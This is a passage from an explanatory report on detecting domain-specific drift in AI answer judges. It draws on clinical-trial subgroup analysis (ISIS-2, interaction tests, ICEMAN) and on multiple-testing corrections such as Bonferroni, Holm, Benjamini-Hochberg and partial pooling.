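Here α is the share of all items that are bad answers in the group, β is the gap between the group's false-pass rate and the overall one, and γ is the tolerance (unrelated to Domino's γ). The sample has 20 bad medication answers, so α is 0.02. The new judge passes 75% of them. If it passes 30% of bad answers overall, β is 0.45 and the product αβ is 0.009. That is below a tolerance of 0.01, so the judge would satisfy the definition. At that tolerance, a group with α below 0.01 could never violate the definition, even if the judge passed every bad answer in the group.

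Multicalibration applies the same idea to judges that give probabilities. It requires the probabilities to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection, not only on average. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced the requirement, guarantees this only for groups above a minimum share of the population. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) instead weights each group's error by its size, so with a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up 5% of the items could still have a calibration error of 20 percentage points.

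The same paper proves that, when the number of groups can grow as the permitted error ε shrinks, the number of labelled items needed for multicalibration grows roughly as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as many labels instead of four. For a fixed number of groups, the rate for multicalibration is also 1/ε².

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate error margins that hold for all groups at once, even if the auditor chooses which to report after seeing the data. They applied their methods to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Using data on 6,781 people, they checked 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, and flagged those whose false positive rate was more than five points above average. They limited the expected share of flags that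 were false to 10%.

The method is again weakest on small groups. Cherian and Candès's first version of the margins was so wide that it was useful only for the largest groups. A rescaled version works for many more, but its guarantee was still loose in one test with 4,000 data points and 1,275 overlapping groups. The test used prediction ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The method could guarantee only that they did so at least 80.2% of the time in every group covering a fifth of the input range.

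### Why a discovered group looks worse than it is

Even if a judge is equally accurate on every kind of answer, its measured accuracy will be lower on some groups by chance, and the lowest figure tends to fall as a search covers more groups. For a judge that is 90% accurate throughout, the worst of ten random groups of 50 answers typically comes out at about 84%, and the worst of 20 at about 82%. On fresh answers of the same kind as those in the worst group, the judge's expected accuracy would again be 90%.

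Using the errors to form the groups makes this bias worse. As Kearns and colleagues point out, one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Domino would produce such a group if γ were very large, and the judge would score 0% on it however good its other verdicts were. Clinical trialists distrust subgroup findings partly because of the same bias.

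Subgroups with long descriptions deserve particular suspicion, because a search with enough properties to choose from can describe almost any handful of mistakes. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports a slice search that found a 95% error rate among items that had one property and lacked two others. The paper treats this as a candidate, not a confirmed finding, and warns that a long combination is not separate evidence that each property in it explains the errors.

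**Sample splitting** is the simplest remedy. The developer randomly divides the labelled answers in half, finds groups in one half, fixes the rule that defines each group, and measures each group's error rate in the other half. This estimate is unbiased because those answers were not used to choose the groups. But it uses only half the data, which may contain few answers from a small group.

The table gives the chance of detecting a fall in a group's accuracy from 90% to 70%, using a one-sided test against the known 90% with a false alarm rate of 2–4%.

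| Answers in the group | Test uses all of them | Test uses half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 81% |
| 14 | 64% | 35% |

The middle column assumes someone named the group before looking at the data. The last column is optimistic too, because it assumes the other half was enough to find the group.

Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, add that a rare group may be entirely missing from one half of the data. They also warn that a fresh sample isn't enough if the developer tests many discovered groups on it and reports only the worst. The developer then needs to correct for the number of groups, as with named domains.

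A company with a running product can use its whole original sample to look for failing groups and then collect new labels only for the groups it suspects, which is cheaper than splitting the sample. Once it has a rule such as "answers about doses for children", it can search its logs for new answers that fit and have people label 50 of them.

**Selective inference** uses all the data both to find the groups and to test them, but changes the test. An ordinary test calculates how often chance would produce a difference this large. A selective test calculates this only among datasets from which the algorithm would have picked the same groups. Bi and colleagues describe exact selective tests for k-means and hierarchical clustering. Each test is valid only for a specific algorithm and statistical model, and can have low power because accounting for the selection uses up some of the information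 in the data. These tests wouldn't automatically cover a process in which a language model reads the errors and defines the groups.

A third approach is to run the whole search on artificial data with no real groups in it. Bi and colleagues cite ClusterDE, a genomics method that does this. For a judge, the developer could shuffle the judge's verdicts among all the answers that people labelled bad, rerun the search, and repeat both steps a few hundred times. This shows how bad the worst group tends to look when the errors have nothing to do with content. It takes computing time but no further labels, and it works with any automated search. However, it only tests whether the discovered group is worse than chance would explain, and the group's measured error rate is still likely to be too high.

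### What a search can't find

No search can find a failure that is missing from the labelled sample. If one question in 500 is about a particular drug interaction, a random sample of 1,000 answers has a 14% chance of containing none of them and a 95% chance of containing fewer than five. Most of those few answers may be good, and good answers can't be used to test whether the judge catches bad ones.

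Errors that the judge shares with the human labellers also go undetected, because they count as agreement. Careless labels can make the judge appear to fail on a group where it is right, so the developer should have a second expert relabel some examples from any suspicious group.

Other errors may not form groups. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) used short code filters to recognise common mistakes in models' output. For one model writing a specialised programming language, the best three filters caught 51.7% of the errors, but all 20 together caught only about 74%, leaving about a quarter that fitted none of the patterns. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool such as Domino can give a false sense of security for this reason, and advise developers to keep running standard evaluations on representative, accurately labelled data.

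A developer has to create or collect new items to find failures outside the sample. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) can suggest where to look. It catalogues the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets and highlights neglected types, such as leaving out required details and misreading the question. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automates the search by generating new questions that expose a model's failures and then clustering those failures.

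Both were designed for models that answer questions, but a developer could adapt the idea to a judge by planting known faults in good answers. For example, multiplying a correct children's dose by ten produces an answer that the judge should clearly fail, and it needs little new expert labelling. If the judge passes many such answers, it has a real weakness. The test can't show how often that weakness matters in practice, because planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than the assistant's real mistakes.

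## Why do clinical trialists distrust subgroup findings, and does their caution carry over?

Clinical trialists distrust subgroup findings because a trial large enough to show whether a drug works is usually too small to show which patients it helps, and because anyone who checks enough subgroups will find one that looks different by chance. Both problems also affect checks on AI judges. But trialists usually assume the average result applies to everyone unless there is strong evidence otherwise, and that assumption is dangerous for a judge that may have changed in one domain.

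### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known warning about subgroup findings comes from ISIS-2, a trial of treatments for suspected heart attacks, reported in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988). The trial enrolled 17,187 patients and gave half of them aspirin for a month and the other half placebo tablets. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group had died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of the placebo group. Aspirin reduced the odds of vascular death by 23%, a difference that chance would almost never produce in a trial this large.

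The researchers then divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% (standard error 13 points) for patients born under Gemini or Libra, but lowered them by 28% (standard error 5 points) for everyone else. In a radio interview recounted in SHEU's *Astrology, aspirin and your heart*, Richard Peto, one of the researchers, said that *The Lancet* had asked for subgroup results, which he opposed on principle. His team eventually supplied them, but added the star signs to show how misleading such results can be.

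Chance can easily produce a result like this. Suppose aspirin reduces the odds of death by 23% for everyone. If someone splits the trial's patients evenly into twelve groups, there is still about a 55% chance that at least one group will do worse on aspirin than on placebo.

The ISIS-2 group argued that the best estimate of aspirin's effect on a Gemini is the effect on all patients, rather than the effect measured in Geminis. For medically meaningful groups, they accepted that the size of the effect might vary but expected its direction to be the same. In two such groups, people with diabetes and people with an earlier heart attack, the measured effect differed from that in other patients about as much as it did between star signs, and the researchers didn't believe those differences either. Among patients with an earlier heart attack, for example, aspirin clearly reduced further attacks,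 so it was implausible that the drug did nothing to prevent deaths.

### One significant result and one that isn't

Researchers commonly claim a subgroup difference after testing each group separately and finding a significant effect in only one. Wang, Lagakos and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in Medicine — Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials*, call this a mistake, because testing a drug separately in women and men doesn't test whether its effect differs between them.

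The same mistake is easy to make with a judge. Suppose a judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on both tax and medication after an update, measured on separate samples of answers before and after. With 200 tax answers in each sample, the p-value is about 0.005, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in 200 tries. With 50 medication answers in each, it is about 0.16. A team that looked only at significance would conclude that the judge had got worse on tax but not on medication, although accuracy fell by the same amount on both.

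This can happen even when the groups are the same size. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a drug's overall effect has only about a 51% chance of detecting the same effect in half of its patients. So even if the drug works equally well in both halves, there is about a 50% chance that exactly one half will show a significant effect.

*Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) measured the problem using simulated trials in which the drug had the same effect in both subgroups. Testing each subgroup separately wrongly suggested a difference in 7–66% of the trials, depending mainly on whether the drug had an overall effect. An interaction test, which directly compares the effects in the two subgroups, did so in 5%, its intended false alarm rate.

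An interaction test compares the two effects directly. If d₁ and d₂ are the effects in two separate groups and SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors, the test statistic is

z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

A z value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. In the judge example, d₁ and d₂ are both −10 points, so z is zero.

Fingerhut, Uranues and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials*, give an example from their trial of a patch meant to prevent leaks from the cut end of the pancreas. Among patients whose surgeons had sewn the pancreas closed, 17 of 65 had leaks without the patch and 7 of 70 with it (p = 0.014). Among patients whose surgeons had used staples, 19 of 90 had leaks without the patch and 19 of 90 with it (p = 0.855).

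The interaction test gives much weaker evidence for the contrast than those p-values appear to. Fingerhut and colleagues report an interaction p-value of 0.034, and a simple calculation from the published counts, applying the formula above to the log odds ratio, gives about 0.06. Fingerhut and colleagues also chose this subgroup after the trial had found nothing in about a dozen other characteristics.

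An interaction test doesn't protect against that kind of selection. The star signs pass one easily, with a z of about 3 and a p-value of about 0.003. But the researchers could have picked any of 66 pairs of signs, and multiplying the p-value by 66 to allow for this raises it to about 0.2.

### Why differences are hard to detect

Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why a trial designed to measure an average effect is usually too small to measure a difference between subgroups. Suppose a trial has N patients, half of whom get the drug, and the standard deviation of their outcomes is σ. The estimated effect is the difference between two averages, each based on N/2 patients, so its standard error is

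√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

Now suppose half the patients are women. The interaction is the drug's effect in women minus its effect in men, so it depends on four averages, each based on N/4 patients. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many patients. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, the required number quadruples again, to 16 times as many.

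In a 2023 follow-up, Gelman shows how much the answer depends on the size of the interaction. The average effect is 20 in every row of this table.

| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | The same |

Brookes and colleagues found the same in simulations. They also found that detecting an interaction less than a fifth as large as the average effect takes at least 100 times the sample needed to detect the average effect.

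A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction half as large. The few trials that detect the interaction will overestimate it, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance. In Gelman's example, the significant estimates average more than three times the true value.

Unequal groups make things worse. Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor*, give the variance of the interaction when one group makes up a share p of the patients:

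4σ² / (p(1 − p)N).

The variance of the average effect is 4σ²/N, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes 1/(p(1 − p)) times as many patients, where p is the subgroup's share of the patients. That is four times as many for a subgroup with half the patients, but 21 times as many for one with 5%, which is medication's share of the company's answers.

Suppose a new judge is four points less accurate than the old one in most domains and six points less accurate on medication. Average accuracy falls by 4.1 points, while the interaction, the extra fall on medication, is two points. Detecting the interaction would therefore take nearly 90 times as many answers as detecting the average fall.

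But the rule reverses if only medication changes. The interaction is then the whole fall in medication accuracy, d, while the average falls by only p × d. Putting these into the same formula, the sample needed for the interaction is

p / (1 − p)

times the sample needed for the average. With p at 5%, that is one nineteenth. For a fall from 90% to 70%, the true ratio is closer to one twelfth, because verdicts vary more when accuracy is lower. The company would need about 1,200 answers in each sample to detect the interaction, compared with about 14,700 to detect the fall in the average. "Interactions need 16 times the sample" is therefore good advice about drift that affects every domain to a slightly different degree, but not about drift confined to one.

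### What happened to published subgroup claims

Few subgroup claims in medicine have strong support. *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach et al., 2017) examined 64 trials that made 117 such claims in their abstracts. Only 46 claims had a significant interaction test, and researchers had planned only 13 of those 46 analyses in advance. Later studies had tried to confirm just five of the 46, and none succeeded.

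Zero confirmations in five attempts is weaker evidence against subgroup claims than it sounds. Even if 45% of such claims were true and every attempt to confirm a true one succeeded, all five attempts would fail about one time in 20. Some of the attempts may also have been too small to detect a real effect. The other 41 claims may be more worrying, because nobody had properly checked them.

Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, found similar problems in 379 cancer trials published between 2004 and 2020. Only 17% reported an interaction test, and only one trial corrected for the number of subgroup comparisons. Trials that missed their main goal made about two more comparisons on average than trials that met it, which suggests that some researchers used subgroups to try to rescue a disappointing result. One trial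 found no overall difference between two treatments after surgery for stomach cancer, but its subgroup results suggested that adding radiotherapy might help patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. A second trial tested the added radiotherapy in those patients and found no benefit.

Some false subgroup claims have affected patients' care. *A randomized trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone in threatened stroke* (1978) followed 585 patients and found that aspirin reduced strokes and deaths by 31%, but that the benefit depended on sex and was significant only in men. US regulators at first approved aspirin for this use only in men. Several later trials established that low-dose aspirin helps prevent further strokes in both sexes, as *Effect of Aspirin Dosage on Stroke Risk in Women* (1999) notes.

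Researchers still make the same mistake about aspirin, now in the opposite direction. The review *Sex and hypertensive organ damage* reports "differences" between men and women in how well aspirin prevents a first stroke. In trials with 135,641 participants in total, aspirin reduced the odds of an ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery, by 24% in women. The estimated reduction in men was 6% and not significant. But the estimate for men was so imprecise that an interaction test, calculated from the published intervals, gives a p-value of about 0.29, which is weak evidence of any difference between the sexes.

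Other subgroup findings have turned out to be right. Cetuximab and panitumumab are antibodies that treat bowel cancer by blocking EGFR, a receptor that triggers cell growth. Some mutations keep KRAS, a protein further along the same signalling pathway, permanently active, so blocking the receptor has little effect. Researchers tested stored tumour samples from completed trials and found that patients with KRAS mutations did not benefit from the drugs, while many other patients did. Several trials showed the same pattern, and doctors now test for these mutations before prescribing either drug.

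The KRAS analyses came after many of the patients had enrolled, so a finding from a late analysis can still be true. But in that case the biology predicted which patients would benefit, and other trials confirmed the finding. The difference was also large compared with the average effect, and a trial has a reasonable chance of detecting a difference when it is that large.

### Changes in size and changes in direction

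Wang and colleagues distinguish quantitative interactions, in which a treatment helps everyone but some more than others, from qualitative ones, in which it helps some patients and harms others. A doctor can usually ignore a quantitative interaction and treat everyone, but a qualitative one means that some patients should not get the treatment.

The statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for qualitative interactions in 1985. With two groups, it requires significant evidence of benefit in one and of harm in the other, using a one-sided 5% test for each. The star-sign result fails because the apparent harm to Geminis and Libras was 9%, with a standard error of 13 points. An ordinary interaction test suggests that they differed from other patients, but there is no good evidence that aspirin harmed them.

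Whether a quantitative interaction exists can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose a judge's error rate doubles from 10% to 20% on medication and from 2% to 4% on tax. The increase is 10 percentage points on medication and only 2 on tax, but the ratio is the same. A team should therefore choose a scale before it looks at the results. Percentage points are usually more useful because they show how many extra errors to expect. If errors rise in one domain and fall in another, they do so on either scale.

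Trialists generally expect qualitative interactions, in which an effect reverses direction between subgroups, to be rare, because a drug works through much the same mechanism in most patients. There is no comparable reason to expect such reversals to be rare in judges. In Sunkavalli's data, the Llama update made the judge more lenient on one set of English essays and harsher on another. The company's new judge, which improved on tax and got worse on medication, would be another example.

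The judge may change in a more consistent direction across domains that share a rubric, as the Portuguese exam questions did. But a team should check this for its own domains before using the average to estimate the change in any one of them.

### Criteria for a credible finding

ICEMAN, the Instrument for Assessing the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses, is a checklist for deciding how much to believe a subgroup claim. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* describes the version for trials, which has five core questions. Sherry and colleagues applied it to the 101 claims they found in cancer trials. The table adds an equivalent question for a judge.

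| ICEMAN question | Claims that met it, out of 101 | Equivalent for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers predict the direction of the difference? | 7 | Did the team expect the new judge to be more lenient on medication? |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | 9 strongly, 40 weakly | Did the judge shift the same way on another set of medication answers? |
| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | 5 | Did medication clearly change differently from other domains? |
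| Did the researchers test only a few subgroups, or allow for the number? | At most 23 | How many domains and types of error did the team compare? |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | 2 | If "long answers" is a domain, did the team choose the length in advance? |

Sherry and colleagues rated none of the claims as highly credible and seven as moderately credible. (The last question applies only to continuous measures such as age, which partly explains its low figure.)

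ICEMAN's core questions for trials don't include whether a finding is biologically plausible, although other guidelines do. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* (Desai, Pieper and Mahaffey, 2014) cites the statistician Doug Altman's objection that researchers can find a biological explanation for any result. The same objection applies to explanations of a judge's behavior. If a new version appears more lenient on medication, someone will suggest that its developer trained it to be less preachy about health. If it appears stricter, someone will suggest that the developer made it more cautious. Either explanation could be true, but a plausible explanation isn't evidence that the judge has shifted.

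CONSORT 2025, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, is meant to make selective reporting harder. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) states that researchers should report every subgroup analysis they performed and identify which ones they planned in advance. If they made many comparisons, they should discuss this as a limitation. The checklist covers what to report and doesn't prescribe statistical methods.

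### What carries over to judges

Planning ahead is as useful for testing judges as for testing drugs, and much easier. Before running a new judge, a team can write down which domains it will check, whether it is looking for false passes or false fails, and how large a change would matter. Without a plan, the team can always find some domain that got worse, or some reason to dismiss one that did. Even with a plan, checking many domains can produce false alarms, as Wang and colleagues point out about trials.

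Low power is also a problem in both clinical trials and judge evaluations. The ISIS-2 group warned that a lack of evidence of benefit in one subgroup is not good evidence that the treatment doesn't work there. An earlier trial of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, had found no significant benefit in patients over 65 or in those treated more than six hours after their symptoms began. ISIS-2 confirmed that the drug helped both groups. The equivalent mistake with a judge is to treat a non-significant fall in accuracy on 50 medication answers as proof that the judge still works in that domain.

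In both fields, a surprising result also needs to be confirmed on new data. Rerunning the judge on the same 50 answers shows whether its verdicts are stable, but not whether those answers were representative.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Some advice for trials would be harmful if a team applied it to judges. Desai and colleagues recommend against subgroup analysis when a trial's overall result is negative. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* likewise proposes that guidelines should normally ignore a subgroup finding unless the whole trial showed a benefit. This makes sense when researchers are tempted to rescue a failed trial. But the company can deploy the new judge when it finds no overall change. If it then skipped the subgroup analysis, it would miss a fall in accuracy on medication that a gain on tax had cancelled out.

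The consequences of error are different too. The ISIS-2 group estimated that giving streptokinase to patients it couldn't help might cause one or two unnecessary deaths per thousand, while withholding both streptokinase and aspirin from patients they could help might cause about 50 deaths per thousand. Believing a false subgroup finding could therefore be much worse than ignoring a true one. For a judge of medical answers, missing a real shift is usually worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm takes some expert time and perhaps delays an update, while a missed shift means the judge keeps passing dangerous answers.

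Teams can also check a suspicious result much faster than trialists can. Confirming a subgroup finding in medicine may take another trial and several years, which helps explain why so few of the claims in Wallach and colleagues' survey had been checked. A company can run both judges on new medication answers in minutes and have experts label them in hours. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, tests on two independent samples will both give false alarms only 0.25% of the time. But requiring two alarms makes it easier to miss a real problem. If each test has 70% power, both will detect it only 49% of the time, so the second sample should be larger than the first.

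The biggest statistical advantage over a clinical trial is that both versions of a judge can grade the same answer. A patient in ISIS-2 took either aspirin or placebo tablets, so nobody could observe that patient's outcome on the other treatment. *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots* (Bornkamp, Lu and Bretz, 2026) describes a method that has to construct a stand-in for each patient's treatment effect using statistical models. The method averages these stand-ins within each subgroup and compares the result with the overall effect. It then randomly reverses the patients' deviations from the overall effect many times, to see how extreme the most extreme subgroup would look if the treatment worked equally well for everyone. The paper illustrates this with 1,408 overlapping subgroups in simulated data based on a heart trial.

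A team comparing judges could use the same approach without the models, because it can see which verdicts changed. For example, it might find that ten medication verdicts went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right. Paired re-scoring, in which both judges grade the same items, also removes the variation from comparing different sets of answers.

### Different from the rest, or below standard?

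An interaction test, which measures whether a judge's accuracy changed more in one domain than in others, can give a different result from a safety check, which determines whether the judge is good enough in that domain. Suppose the company requires at least 85% accuracy on medication, and these are the true figures before and after an update.

| | Medication | Other domains | Medication's change minus the others' | Medication below 85%? |
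|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only medication falls | 90% → 70% | 90% → 90% | −20 points | Yes |
| Every domain falls | 90% → 80% | 90% → 80% | 0 | Yes |
| Medication was always weak | 80% → 80% | 90% → 90% | 0 | Yes |
| A strong domain slips | 98% → 90% | 90% → 90% | −8 points | No |
| Other domains improve | 90% → 90% | 90% → 95% | −5 points | No |

An interaction test would miss the problem in the second and third rows, no matter how many answers the company labelled. With enough data, it would also flag the last two rows, where medication still meets the standard. The fourth row may deserve attention anyway, since errors on medication have risen from 2% to 10%, but the last row describes an update the company should welcome.

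Testing medication on its own is therefore correct for a safety check, even though separate tests are the wrong way to show that two domains differ. The outcome of the check depends on what the company assumes when the data are unclear. If it accepts the judge unless accuracy is significantly below 85%, a small sample makes the judge more likely to pass. Even the original judge's 90% on medication didn't show that it met an 85% standard, because the confidence interval extended well below 85%. To show that, the company would need enough labelled answers to rule out accuracy below 85%.

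Once the company knows that medication is below standard, the interaction test helps identify the cause. If accuracy fell together in every domain, the likely cause is the new model or a change to the general instructions, and the company might return to the old judge. If accuracy fell only in medication, the company should look first at the medication rules and the answers whose verdicts changed.

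## Should the alarm threshold be stricter when many domains are tested?

The threshold should be stricter if an alarm in any one domain blocks a whole update. It can stay the same, or even be looser, if an alarm only leads the company to label more answers in that domain. Statisticians have argued about correcting for multiple tests for decades, partly because they had different consequences in mind.

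Suppose the company's assistant grows to cover twenty domains, and the company tests each one separately after an update. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the judge hasn't changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Testing for false passes and false fails separately would mean running forty tests, which would raise the chance of at least one false alarm to 87%. Statisticians call this problem multiplicity. A team that has to investigate a false alarm after most updates may well stop taking alarms seriously.

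### Three corrections

Suppose tests on the company's original ten domains gave the following p-values, from smallest to largest. The last three columns show each domain's threshold under three common corrections.

| Domain | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Tax | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| Housing | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
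| Travel | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| Cooking | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| Five others | 0.15 to 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.010 to 0.050 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

With no correction, the company would flag the first five domains.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With ten domains, the threshold is 0.005, and only medication meets it. This limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm across all the tests, to at most 5%. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020) give a short proof in *Dealing with multiple testing*. If M₀ of the ten domains haven't changed, each has at most a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one is at most M₀ × 0.5%, which can't exceed 5%. The proof holds whichever domains have changed, even if the tests are correlated.

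*Letting Go of Multiplicity Control* (2021) describes Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it flags medication and tax. Holm's method never flags fewer domains than Bonferroni, and it has the same guarantee because all M₀ unchanged domains are still left when it reaches the first of them, so the threshold is at most 0.05/M₀.

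The Benjamini-Hochberg method sets the threshold for each p-value at 0.05/10 times its rank. It finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then flags that domain and every domain with a smaller p-value. Travel has the largest p-value that qualifies, at 0.019 against a threshold of 0.020, so the method flags four domains. Housing is one of them, even though it misses its own threshold.

This method controls the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false. If no domain has changed, every alarm is false, so the chance of any alarm is still at most 5% when the tests are independent. But the threshold loosens as more domains show real changes. If nine of twenty domains have clearly shifted, a p-value of 0.025 or lower is enough to flag a tenth.

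The choice between these methods may make only a small difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared them on simulated pass/fail data. Power was 21% with Bonferroni, 22% with Holm and 26% with Benjamini-Hochberg, and the family-wise error rate was between 2.3% and 2.5% for all three. Holm's error rate was 1.8% with 50 items and 0.2% with 15. The tests were stricter than intended, probably because small pass/fail samples have few possible results. A company with 50 answers per domain may therefore be using a stricter threshold than it thinks.

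Overlapping domains can cause the opposite problem. Luschei and Brannath (2025), in *Family-wise error rate control in clinical trials with overlapping populations*, simulated a treatment that greatly helped one subgroup and slightly harmed a larger one, so its average effect was zero in both of the overlapping populations they tested. A standard correction should have kept the family-wise error rate at 2.5%, but the rate rose to 18–19% because the test ignored random variation in the mix of subgroups, which pushed the measured average away from zero.

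The effects in this example were extreme, with the helped subgroup gaining eight times the standard deviation of individual outcomes. A developer who tests both "all medical answers" and "all Spanish answers" could still have a milder version of the problem. The developer can avoid it by fixing each subject's share of the sample in advance.

### The argument over whether to correct

*Multiple significance tests* (1995), a short guide in the medical journal *BMJ*, argues for correction because a lone significant result among many tests deserves little weight. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, gives the example of a useless drug that could win approval on any of five outcomes. Without correction, it would have about a 23% chance of approval.

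The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued against routine correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He said it assumes a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the default explanation for everything in the data. He thought this contradicted the basic premise of science, that nature follows regular laws. Correction also makes researchers miss more real effects, and he wanted them to explore leads even if some turned out to be wrong.

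Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, also argued that correction makes the meaning of a result depend on what else the researcher tested. With such a correction, a doctor might call a patient's blood count abnormal, then call the same count normal after ordering a second, unrelated test. It is also unclear whether to count all the tests in one paper, all those from one study, or all those a researcher has ever run.

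Perneger also claimed that Bonferroni can show only that some difference exists, not where it is. Frane correctly replies that this describes a single overall test, whereas Bonferroni gives a result for each comparison, so in the company's list it identifies medication. Correction is needed even if some of the null hypotheses are false, since two true ones are enough to nearly double the chance of a false alarm. Frane accepts that choosing which tests to count takes judgment, but so does choosing a sample size.

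A more serious objection is that a stricter threshold misses more real effects. Frane's answer is to collect a larger sample, or to make no claim until a larger study confirms the result. But with twenty domains, the Bonferroni correction nearly doubles the number of labels each domain needs for 80% power. A company that can't afford the extra labels will miss more real shifts, and it may keep using the judge in the meantime.

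Pawitan and Sjölander show why logic alone can't settle whether to correct for the number of tests. They describe a cancer drug trial that compared ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for a measure of how well patients could function, and a Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07. If the researchers had named this measure in advance as their main interest, they wouldn't have needed a correction. A second team that received only the data on that measure could also call the result significant. The data on the measure are the same in each case. Researchers use p-values both to weigh evidence and to limit how often their decisions are wrong, and the number of tests matters only for the second purpose.

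For a judge, the second purpose is usually the relevant one, and even Perneger accepts correction for it. His example is a factory that tests a sample of light bulbs from each batch and rejects the batch if too many are faulty. If the factory took twenty samples and rejected the batch whenever any one failed, it would throw away too many good batches. He also accepts correction when researchers repeat the same test in many subgroups without a prior reason to expect differences. A company that rejects an update whenever any of twenty domains fails fits both cases.

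The company may have a good reason to set a looser threshold for medication. Bonferroni's proof allows unequal thresholds as long as they add up to 5%. The company could give medication 2.5% and divide the other 2.5% equally among the remaining nineteen domains. For a shift of four standard errors, this raises the power on medication from 84% to 96% and lowers it on each of the others to 78%. But the company has to choose the split before it sees the results.

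Some researchers correct only part of their analysis for multiple testing. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, corrected its tests of individual words but not its comparisons across nine domains and several models and measures. It therefore treats patterns across domains as descriptive. That is a reasonable compromise for a paper, but a company still has to decide whether to deploy the judge.

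### Partial pooling instead of correction

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) recommend partial pooling instead of a stricter threshold. Partial pooling pulls each group's estimate toward the average of all groups. They think an effect is almost never exactly zero, at least in social science, so they worry less about false alarms than about getting an effect's direction or size badly wrong.

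Suppose a judge's measured change in a domain is d, with standard error s. The average change across domains is m, and the true changes vary around m with standard deviation τ. If they follow a normal distribution, the partially pooled estimate is

(m/τ² + d/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²).

A noisy estimate moves further toward the average than a precise one. If the domains seem to have changed by similar amounts, τ is small and all the estimates move closer together.

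Gelman and colleagues compared ordinary tests with partial pooling in a simulation modelled on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The true effects varied little compared with the noise. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between two schools in 47% of the simulations, while partial pooling did so in only 5%.

| | Ordinary tests | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
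| Significant comparisons with the right direction | 63% | 89% |

According to these figures, partial pooling improved reliability by removing about 98% of the claims that had the wrong direction, but it also removed about 90% of those that had the right one.

Partial pooling can also make real effects easier to find. In a programme for premature infants at eight sites, the benefit was significant at seven sites under ordinary tests but at only five after a Bonferroni correction. When Gelman and colleagues also divided the infants by birth weight, several Bonferroni intervals included zero, while none of the partially pooled intervals came close to including it. The results were mostly similar across sites, so each site's data strengthened the evidence at the others. A judge that had become slightly more lenient in every domain would be a similar case.

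Gelman and colleagues' argument is weaker if most effects are close to zero. They accept this for genetics, and say Bonferroni "may not be such a bad idea" for a claim that attractive parents have more daughters. Drift confined to one domain is closer to these exceptions than to the infant programme. Switching a judge's underlying model probably changes every domain a little, but editing a single medical rule may leave most of them almost unchanged.

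### Which test finds a shift in one domain?

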